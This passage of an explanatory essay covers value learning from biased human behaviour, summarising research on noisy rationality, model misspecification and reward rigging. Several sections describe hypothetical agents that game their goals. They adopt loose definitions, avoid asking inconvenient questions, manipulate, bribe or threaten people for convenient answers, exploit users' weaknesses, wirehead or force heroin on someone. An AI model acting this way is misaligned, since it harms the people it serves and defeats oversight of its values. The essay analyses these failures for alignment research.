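The problem is harder for some things people value than for others. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the world, and Wentworth expects even an alien with very different concepts could recognise it, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Ana's salad bar is an easy case too. She and her assistant can mean the same shop even when they disagree about whether it is open, so the assistant can correct her belief without changing her values, as it could with the misinformed smoker. Ghosts are harder, because correcting a person's belief in them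 removes the thing the person cared about.

Lang and Forré's model can at least represent the case. In the model, "happy ghosts" would be a feature that evaluators sometimes believe in but that no real event has, so its true strength would always be zero. An agent using the model would therefore give the feature no weight. That may be right for someone who leaves food out for ghosts only because she thinks they are hungry, but it would be a poor answer for someone who, on learning that there are no ghosts, would want to keep the custom in memory of her grandparents.

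A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that designers shouldn't choose between these answers themselves, because people also have preferences about how their values should carry over into a better picture of the world. People revise their concepts all the time and have views about which revisions are reasonable. The commenter suggested that the agent learn how people would endorse changing their beliefs, and use beliefs revised in that way. This would also protect people from an agent with strange opinions. If an agent became convinced that the moon was made of cheese, it could not act on that belief for someone who had no reason to trust it. But to learn which revisions people endorse, the agent would have to interpret what they say and do about their own beliefs, which would also require assumptions about their biases and knowledge.

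## How much harm does a wrong model of bias do?

No model of a person's biases will be exactly right, so designers need to know how fast the harm grows with the error. If slightly wrong models led only to slightly wrong inferred values, designers could improve their models step by step and expect better agents. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people, because researchers choose the reward function and the bias themselves and so know the right answer. With a real person, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, researchers can't check an inference without knowing what the person values, and measuring those values already requires assumptions about the person's biases.

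### Why noisy rationality turns a habit into a value

The usual default is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how consistent they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best action.

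Suppose Ana would rather eat salad but gives in to temptation and buys a doughnut on four days out of five. Under noisy rationality, odds of 4 to 1 mean that β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the doughnut is worth 1.39 more than the salad. A designer who thinks Ana is less consistent might set β to 0.1, but then the doughnut is worth 13.9 more. No positive β puts the salad first, because the formula assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, and Ana usually chooses the doughnut.

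Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent that assumes noisy rationality is sure to identify people's best actions only if people take those actions more often than any others. Their errors can otherwise follow any pattern. This result applies to people who try every action at least occasionally, and the guarantee covers only the environment where the agent watched them. If the agent also has to rank all the inferior policies correctly, its model can be wrong only about the noise parameter β. An agent that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any errors, because it has to treat each one as the best action available.

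In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. But a system that assumes noisy rationality can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the system attributes the student's behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards, it may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

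Systems that learn from people's comparisons of AI outputs usually assume noisy rationality too, with a single fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this treats systematic bias as evenly spread noise, and proposes varying β so that less reliable judgements count for less. That should help when some of a person's judgements are sounder than others. But lowering β reduces the influence of a biased judgement without correcting it, and someone still has to decide which judgements are unreliable.

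### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data, so that designers wouldn't have to guess them. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby rewards without foreseeing it, foresaw the temptation and took a longer route to avoid it, looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated the risk of slipping, or underestimated it. Each of these six kinds also had a noisy version, for twelve in total. The system saw 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to represent the planner.

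Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to add assumptions, including that a person plans the same way in similar grids. One version of the system was also given the rewards behind 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. Another version was given no rewards, but started with a network that already imitated perfect planning, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score was the share of the possible reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

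| How the system modelled people | Share of possible reward, averaged over all twelve kinds | Correct predictions of a perfect planner's moves in new grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

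The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a starting assumption about how well people plan, the system made the best predictions but learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Its score was 2.6% for all twelve kinds, which suggests that the network predicted people's behaviour without using the rewards at all.

Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues thought that this gain was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which is only a rough planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network that knew some rewards. The exact calculation also did better on people who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it, by 96.1% to 91.1%, although it made no allowance for temptation. However, its score fell to 8.7% for some of the noisy people, and its average over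 all twelve kinds of people was 71.9%. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people was therefore better only when they behaved consistently.

The task also limited the harm from a wrong model. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect planning often worked because people usually reached the best square eventually. A system that had found that square could collect nearly all the reward by sending someone there to stay, without understanding why the person had taken a strange route.

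### A biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer could learn about a person's reward function if it knew the person's bias exactly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The observer tried to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates after watching up to 30 actions. For seven of the eight kinds, at some strength of the irrationality, the observer learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Other strengths of irrationality, especially extreme ones, often made inference worse.

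A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their values than a rational person's, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever they value. In one of the grids, a rational person always detours round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so the observer never learns whether they value the smaller one. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward if they value it, which shows the observer that they do.

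The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake the car in front. The observer's score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 50% for drivers with the shortest horizon and 25%, no better than a guess, for those with the longest. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

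All this depends on the observer knowing the person's bias. When the observer assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they never considered a distant one. An observer that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the nearby reward is worth at least nearly as much to them as the distant one. In the driving task, an observer that learns nothing still gives the true reward function a 25% chance, while one that misreads the evidence might become 97% sure of a wrong candidate and leave the true one with 1% (the last two figures are invented).

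A roughly correct model avoided much of the harm. An observer that correctly modelled a person as short-sighted, but was wrong about the degree or even the form of the short-sightedness, often did far better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Designers may therefore get most of the benefit by identifying the right kind of bias. But Chan and colleagues gave the observer that information, which an agent can't get from behaviour alone.

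### Do small errors stay small?

A model of a person can include the right kind of bias and still be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except for a small quirk that happens to match the data.

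Suppose an assistant assumes that people set their thermostats close to the temperature they like, and it sees Ana set hers to 21.370042 degrees. Suppose also that people who like a cold flat oddly choose exactly that number one time in a thousand. The assistant's model is almost right about them. But someone who likes 21 degrees would choose that exact number only about once in millions of tries. The setting is therefore strong evidence that Ana likes the cold, but the assistant concludes that she likes 21 degrees.

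Hong and colleagues show that such a person can exist for any record of behaviour, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on precisely the actions that the agent observed. They also prove that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model under a condition on people's behaviour, strong log-concavity:

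average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error measures how far the predicted probabilities of actions are from the real ones in the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when behaviour points more sharply to one set of values.

The condition excludes people who stop taking an action as they come to value something more, then take it again as they value that thing even more. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Beth, the diner who plans around her own weakness, breaks this seemingly safe condition, because she avoids the doughnut shop's street only when her liking for the café is neither weak nor very strong. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails too, though they argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

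Their experiments support the hopeful result. In three small grids, an agent had to infer how much a goal was worth to simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, it had to infer where a simulated player was trying to land a spacecraft. In both settings, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

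Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour. They then gave the agent a series of models of the player, ranging from near-perfect play to that imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the agent inferred the position of the landing pad, with no sudden failures. This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The pad's position was the only unknown in the reward, a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had placed the pad themselves. Misjudging gravity is also clearly a mistake, whereas people can disagree about whether giving in to a doughnut is one.

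Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure reward error by squared distance, which can be tiny even between a reward function and its exact reverse if both use small numbers. Their own measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they are opposites. On this measure, they prove that an agent that assumes noisy rationality has no guarantee of a small reward error, however accurately its model predicts behaviour. Someone who barely prefers salad and someone who barely prefers doughnuts both choose almost at random, so a slight change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Ana has little at stake in that example, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it compares only the direction of preferences,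 not their strength.

Errors about a person's patience can do more damage. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later, would lead to nearly correct results. In a later paper, they proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, means the results are no longer guaranteed to be nearly correct. The same is true of errors about what actions lead to.

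Suppose Ana values tomorrow's rewards at 98% of today's and her assistant assumes 99%. One candidate reward function gives her 99 million points when she arrives at her mother's house and takes away 100 million when she leaves the next day. The visit is worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 at the assistant's rate, so this candidate fits her behaviour exactly as well as one without the gain and loss. The visit is worth 99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1 million points at Ana's rate, which outweighs everything else she cares about. An agent that adopted this candidate and then planned with the correct rate would send her to her mother's as often as it could.

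This doesn't contradict the proof by Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward function fits the data best and so exclude ties like this one. The assumption is reasonable in their experiments, where the agent had one number to find. Skalse and Abate reply that it fails in most real cases. They accept that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove some bad ones, provided the true one stays on the list. A small modelling error is therefore much safer when designers already know almost everything about the person's goal, as they do with a landing pad. Designers have no such assurance when an agent has to infer a person's values as a whole, although the theorems don't show that large errors would be common.

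*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where people are slightly mistaken about a task's objective. Their mistake adds a fixed loss when an agent uses the learned reward function in a new environment. The loss is small if the mistake is small, but more demonstrations do not remove it. A wrong assumption about the amount of noise in people's behavior only rescales the reward.

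*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who improve with practice. In one of its models, the total error in a person's estimates of the rewards grows more slowly than the number of choices they have made. If it grows with the square root of that number, for example, the average error over 10,000 choices is a tenth of the average over 100. This model could describe someone finding out which cafés they like, but not Ana's temptation if it is as strong on the hundredth day as on the first.

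### Misusing an accurate model

Even a perfect model of Ana's biases would not help her if the agent used it for some other purpose. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender that offers a user one video a day, chosen from 1,000 random ones, and earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe how a video compares with the user's preferences, such as its genre and storyline. Five more describe tricks that exploit the user's irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, and the chance of finishing a video is

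exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only the first distance affects how much the user benefits. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100 × Δ_R² to the user, and anything else they might have done with the time is worth 0.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. The user has a 52% chance of finishing it and gains 5 points by watching. A second video has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user has a 78% chance of finishing it but loses 5 points by watching. A recommender that optimizes for finished videos offers the second.

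Across 150 simulated users, a system with an accurate model of both their preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos and left them at about −2.4 points. With an aligned system, which always offered the video that best fitted their preferences, users finished only about 46% but ended at about +3. Both systems had an accurate model of the users' preferences, so the harm came from the first system's goal.

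Gorman and Armstrong also simulated systems that had to learn about users from what they watched. One that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm of the systems that aimed to get videos finished, but it became more harmful as it learned users' irrationalities. Another that started with information only about irrationalities was the most harmful at first and improved as it learned users' preferences. The results of both moved towards those of the system that had full information.

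The figures depend on the modelling choices. If Gorman and Armstrong had made a perfectly matched video worth 15 points instead of 10, even the system that exploited users would have left them better off than if they had done something else, though still worse off than the aligned system. The model also gives tricks and preferences equal influence on whether a user finishes a video, but real people may be harder or easier to exploit. Other choices probably understate the harm. The tricks do not harm users directly, and users don't mind if they notice them. The paper also cites a field experiment with a real recommender, in which some clicks came from people who were struggling to find what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would encourage more of this.

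Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of first learning their biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. But an agent that learns from behaviour can't correct for a bias without some model of it, and it could use the same model to exploit the bias. Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to add assumptions by trial and error, watching what the agent does and refining its goal each time. Until the designers finish, the agent may know a lot about people's weaknesses while still pursuing something other than people's values.

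## Could the agent gain by choosing a convenient reading?

The recommender in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation did harm because its designers rewarded it for finished videos. A value learner has the better goal of serving a person's values, but that goal is incomplete until the agent decides what counts as a bias and what an informed person would want. Some answers make the goal easier to reach, and Stuart Armstrong argued that this gives the agent a reason to prefer them. His critics replied that only a badly designed agent would have such a reason.

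### The chocolate bar with a loose definition

Armstrong's argument starts with the agent in *Learning values versus learning knowledge* that is ordered to make chocolate bars but has only an incomplete definition of them. An agent that uses the concept only to understand people does better the more accurately it knows what they mean. But the agent that has to make the bars does better if the definition covers things that are easy to make, and Armstrong suggests it might settle on "any collection of more than one atom". He compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target.

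Armstrong expects the agent to keep its accurate concept under another name, "Schocolate bar". A test of what the agent knows about chocolate might miss the problem, because the agent could answer questions with the accurate concept and fill orders with the loose one.

The same could happen with "bias". Suppose Ana's assistant must satisfy as large a share of her wishes as it can, excluding any that result from bias, and must work out for itself which those are. Seven of her ten wishes are easy to satisfy and three are hard, including a weekly visit to her mother, who lives four hours away. If the assistant counts all ten as values and satisfies only the easy ones, it scores 7 out of 10, but if it attributes the hard ones to bias, it scores 7 out of 7. It could do this and still use an accurate concept of bias to predict which adverts she will fall for.

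The assistant can stretch the meaning of "knowledge" in a similar way. If it serves the wishes that a fully informed Ana would have, it has to estimate what she would say, because nobody can ask her. It could decide that she would agree with whatever is easiest. When the real Ana objects, it can conclude that she doesn't know enough yet, and if she learns the facts and still objects, it can call her objection a bias. The assistant has less room to do this when the decision depends on a simple fact, such as whether the salad bar is open, than when Ana is choosing a career.

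### Would only a bad design do this?

Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, replied that Armstrong had rigged the example to fail. He said that all definitions are incomplete and that people manage very well with them. People don't exploit every gap, though a teenager might claim to have taken out the rubbish because the wastebasket in their own room is empty. Loosemore also objected to the picture of an AI as a utility function with a stack of goals, a design he had rejected as unworkable in the 1980s.

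Other objections in the discussion concerned where an agent's goals get their meaning. An agent that edits its goals to make them easier has no obvious reason to stop at chocolate bars when it could go straight to wireheading, which means taking control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work. Designers have to prevent wireheading in any useful agent, and the same precaution might also prevent loose definitions. One commenter compared separating an agent's goals from its knowledge to building a car whose wheels fall off at the press of a button. An agent that learns language as it operates also needs a general goal of getting language right, so it is unclear why it would make an exception for the sentence that contains its orders.

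Armstrong accepted that a capable agent could apply its understanding to its orders, but said this doesn't mean it would. Something in its program has to make it use its best definitions honestly, and he said nobody had suggested how to write that part. Designers can't write it in English, because they have to write the goals before the agent understands English. Even an agent that already understood English would need a program that made it follow instructions.

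He also thought that filling the gaps in a definition is often a creative task. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gave the example of temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold has at least two modern descendants, the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy, and the scientific study of how heat feels. More knowledge doesn't determine which of them is the real successor.

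The critics showed that Armstrong's argument is less general than he claimed. If an agent's orders refer to whatever people mean by "chocolate bar", and it treats that meaning as a fact to discover, it gains nothing from a loose definition. Armstrong showed that an agent can understand its orders without being designed this way. Neither side showed how often designers would fail to build such an agent. One of Armstrong's premises has also weakened, because developers of language models now train a system on language before training it to follow instructions. Experiments are needed to find out whether such systems then apply concepts as people intend.

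The critics' case is stronger for chocolate than for bias. People agree about nearly every chocolate bar, so an agent that has learned how they use the word has little left to decide. But someone can know exactly how people use the word "bias" and still not know whether Tom was biased when he chose the party, because the answer can depend on whether we judge by consistency, later regret or long-run success. An agent that had mastered the language would still need to choose among these standards, and convenience could affect its choice.

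### Choosing not to ask

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong used a small calculation to show how an agent's goal can interfere with its learning. In his example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth one point if baking is right, and each death is worth one point if killing is right. The agent can also ask which is right before it acts.

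If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an even chance of being worth 3 and so an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer, for an average of 2, so it should ask. But an agent that judges its future actions by its present values, which are split between the two possibilities, counts each result at half its value. It expects only 1 from asking, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Scoring each future by the values the agent would hold in that future, as Dewey's formula does, avoids this mistake.

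That correction doesn't help if the agent can already predict the answer. Suppose it predicts "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent will bake a single cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly divided until someone answers. The agent therefore avoids asking. If cakes were the easy option, it would even give up some value to get the answer.

An agent with a good model of people would have many ways to get convenient answers. Armstrong mentions choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, and using leading or ambiguous questions. In extreme cases the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers. Even an assistant that can only predict when Ana will give in to temptation could choose those moments to ask her whether she wants doughnuts.

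Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function U and every action a:

expected probability of U after action a = probability of U now

The agent can still learn under this condition. An answer can move the probability of "cake" from 50% to 0% or 100%, as long as the agent considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. But an agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must already favour cake, so it can no longer gain by not asking.

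The condition doesn't cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It will make three of the easier thing, which has a 50% chance of being right, so it expects 1.5 points. If a reliable source tells it that the right option is the harder one, its expected score falls to 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the message leaves the probability that "cake" is right at 50%. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must also hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy to make".

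He didn't know how to build an agent that met the stronger condition, and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful. He proposed instead to adjust the agent's score whenever its values change, so that the agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. Such an agent has no reason to manipulate its learning, but also no special reason to learn. It would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain according to its present values.

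### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave general definitions for agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. In their account, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function R, given a complete history h of what the agent did and observed. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it will produce is the same for every policy π the agent could follow:

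Σₕ P(h | π) × Σᵣ P(R | h) × R is the same for every π

The inner sum runs over the candidate reward functions. The same condition must hold from any later point in the agent's history. If some policy can change the average, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the world determines the reward function and the agent's history only provides evidence about which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) × P(w | h)

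Here w ranges over the possible worlds. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The same learning rule can be any of the three kinds, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

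| What the child expects | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable | reveals an answer that is already settled |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable | decides whose answer counts, but favours neither career on average |
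| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable | decides the career |

Now suppose that the child expects the parents to disagree as in the last row, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the child's goal is. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker's reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Asking the mother is worse under both reward functions, but it looks best to the child because the choice of parent also determines which reward function applies.

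Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does make one. Finally, they show that every unriggable process has the same best policy as some uninfluenceable process, provided the uninfluenceable process can draw on a large enough set of possible worlds.

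But an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will nevertheless reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

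The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and the parents to the west and east. Reaching the money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. The standard agent was evenly divided between the two careers until it got its first answer, which it then adopted. The comparison agent pursued whichever career the mother would name if asked, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

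| Expected answers | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, although it knows what she will say | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

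When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent behaves like an assistant that never asks Ana about an inconvenient wish because it expects her to defend it. The agent can do this without a false belief. These agents had only a few squares to explore, under rules the researchers wrote, so the results show what follows from a riggable process but not how common such processes are.

### When an answer is only evidence

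Much depends on whether the agent treats a person's words as settling what they value or as evidence about it. Suppose Ana's assistant thinks it equally likely that she values doughnuts or salad. The right lunch is worth 3 if it is a doughnut and 1 if it is a salad, and the wrong lunch is worth 0. At the counter, she will say "doughnut" whatever she values. In the morning, she will say "doughnut" 90% of the time if she values doughnuts and 20% of the time if she values salad. (These figures are invented.)

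| How the assistant treats her answer | Expected score if it asks at the counter | Expected score if it asks in the morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It settles what she values | 3 | 2.1 |
| It is evidence of what she values | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The first assistant asks at the counter, because it is sure to hear the answer that is worth more. The second learns nothing there, since Ana would say the same thing either way, so it prefers the morning. If she then says "doughnut", the probability that she values doughnuts rises to 82%, and if she says "salad", it falls to 11%. She will say "doughnut" 55% of the time overall, so the average of the two probabilities is 50%, exactly where it started. The rules of probability guarantee this for any way of asking m, where x ranges over the possible answers:

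Σₓ P(x | m) × P(U | x, m) = P(U)

The first assistant can break this rule because it predicts Ana's answers with one model and interprets them with another. It correctly predicts that she will always say "doughnut" at the counter, but ignores this when it interprets her answer.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a chess example of the same mismatch. The agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, the report seems to prove that losing is good, so the agent expects a score of 1. It is certain that the sensor will report a 1, but its beliefs about what losing is worth give that reward a probability of only one third.

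Everitt and Hutter would allow an agent only actions for which these two predictions match. They prove that an agent under this rule can't gain by shifting its evidence. In their example, losing is then worth −⅓ on average, so the agent prefers the neutral result. They expect inverse reinforcement learning to have the same weakness and think a similar rule could fix it. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how designers should give the agent beliefs that match.

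An agent that only approximates the ideal can lose this protection. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Such an agent may gain by altering itself so that its later versions care only about the period it is currently planning for. The essay suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains.

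Designers can also base the agent's goal on a fact it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what someone would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but that no longer affects its goal. The comparison agent in the grid experiment is based on the same idea, because its goal is what the mother would say under a fixed policy of going to ask her.

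This protection makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They would even have to define "asking" and "parent". For Ana's assistant, they would have to specify how her behaviour is evidence of her values, including which behaviour is biased. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) raises the related puzzle that a system seems to need some further standard to judge between supposedly final values. An uninfluenceable process has such a standard built in, but if designers build in the wrong one, the agent has no reason to correct it.

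### The heroin model

During the chocolate-bar discussion, Armstrong offered another example, the heroin model, as a first step towards formalising the problem. In this model, the agent treats a person's values as a fixed fact but still ends up forcing heroin on them. The agent can either inject the person or leave them alone. An injected person will desperately seek more heroin, while someone left alone will moderately avoid it.

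The agent considers five simple possibilities, from strongly wanting heroin to strongly wanting to avoid it. It also considers twenty compound ones, in which what the person wants depends on whether the agent injects them with heroin. The agent scores 2 for satisfying a strong preference and 1 for a mild one, or −2 and −1 for acting against them. It assumes that people are rational, so it takes whatever they seek to be what they value.

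At first the agent doesn't know how people react to heroin. It gives a probability of 45% to a strong dislike of heroin and 45% to a mild one. Even if it assumes the worst about the remaining 10%, the scores are:

inject: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

leave alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

The agent therefore leaves the person alone. Then it learns exactly how people react. If people are rational, the only candidate that fits both reactions is that the person strongly wants heroin if injected and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Under that candidate, injecting them scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the agent forces the drug on them.

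Everything the agent learned was true, but it interpreted the craving as a value when it was an effect of the drug. If it had instead assumed that anyone would crave heroin after an injection, whatever they valued before, it would not have treated the craving as evidence of the person's values. It would still have inferred a mild dislike of heroin from their behaviour when left alone, so leaving them alone would have scored 1 and injecting them at most about −0.45.

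Armstrong's figures also depend on an assumption about scale. A commenter pointed out that someone who craves heroin after an injection would behave the same if everything after the injection were 1,000 points worse. Their behaviour shows what they want once injected, but not whether the injection made them better off. Armstrong agreed that the agent needs some rule for comparing outcomes with and without the injection. The heroin model therefore shows that this kind of agent can go wrong, but the result depends on which rule the designers choose.

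Another objection was that the person may not be irrational, since it makes sense to avoid heroin before an addiction and seek it afterwards. Armstrong replied that if the agent gives someone a single sock, they also start looking for another one. Few people would say that the first sock corrupted their values, even though the pattern of behaviour matches the heroin case. The agent can't tell the cases apart by behaviour alone, so it needs an assumption about which changes in what people want are legitimate.

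Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, accepted that if the agent considered a diverse enough set of models of people, the set would include a correct model of human irrationality, but thought this would still leave the person's values underspecified. The agent's starting beliefs can help, though. Suppose it gives equal probability to people being rational and to the drug causing the craving, and gives the compound preference a prior of 0.5%. The observed behaviour then favours the craving explanation by about 90 to 1, because that explanation fits the mild dislike the agent already thought likely. But this works only because the designers had told the agent that heroin is probably bad. A preference for simple models might have the opposite effect. As *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out, a drugged person may be much simpler to model than an ordinary one, since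 they can look like someone who just maximises the drug's effect.

The agent in the heroin model is certain what the person values before it acts, and the injection doesn't change that belief. So by its own model, it isn't replacing the person's values with more convenient ones, though to an observer it seems to be doing so, like a rigging agent. It might even inject someone who would then want twice as much heroin as it could supply. The injection results from a modelling error, so conservation of expected ethics and Everitt and Hutter's rule wouldn't prevent it. A better model of what the person's behaviour reveals could, but it wouldn't prevent rigging by an agent that can still choose which answers count.

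Ana's assistant could dismiss her wish to visit her mother as a bias because that reading is convenient or because its model of Ana is wrong. To find out which, a designer could make the visit easier, for instance by telling the assistant about a new direct train, without giving it any new evidence about Ana. If the assistant then stops calling the wish a bias, it was choosing the convenient reading. Otherwise, its model of Ana is more likely at fault.

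## Do current language models apply these concepts as intended?

The agent in Armstrong's chocolate-bar argument had to work from an incomplete definition. A modern language model learns the words "bias" and "know" from a huge amount of human writing before anyone gives it a task. When asked why a smoker who wants to quit keeps buying cigarettes, it will answer that the smoker is addicted, not that the smoker enjoys failing. Earlier value learners didn't have this kind of training, and some people think it solves most of the problem.

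### What human writing supplies

When people write about each other, they express the normative assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, they use to judge mistakes. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks are full of people who fool themselves, give in to temptation, or act on bad information. To predict such text, a system has to learn when writers describe someone in these ways. If it learns this well, it acquires normative assumptions that it couldn't infer from behaviour alone.

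This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result, that a user with a fixed bias and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment can produce identical patterns of action, however long anyone watches. Other people's writing gives the model roughly the same assumptions that people use to interpret a user's actions, but it adds no evidence about which of the two a particular user is.

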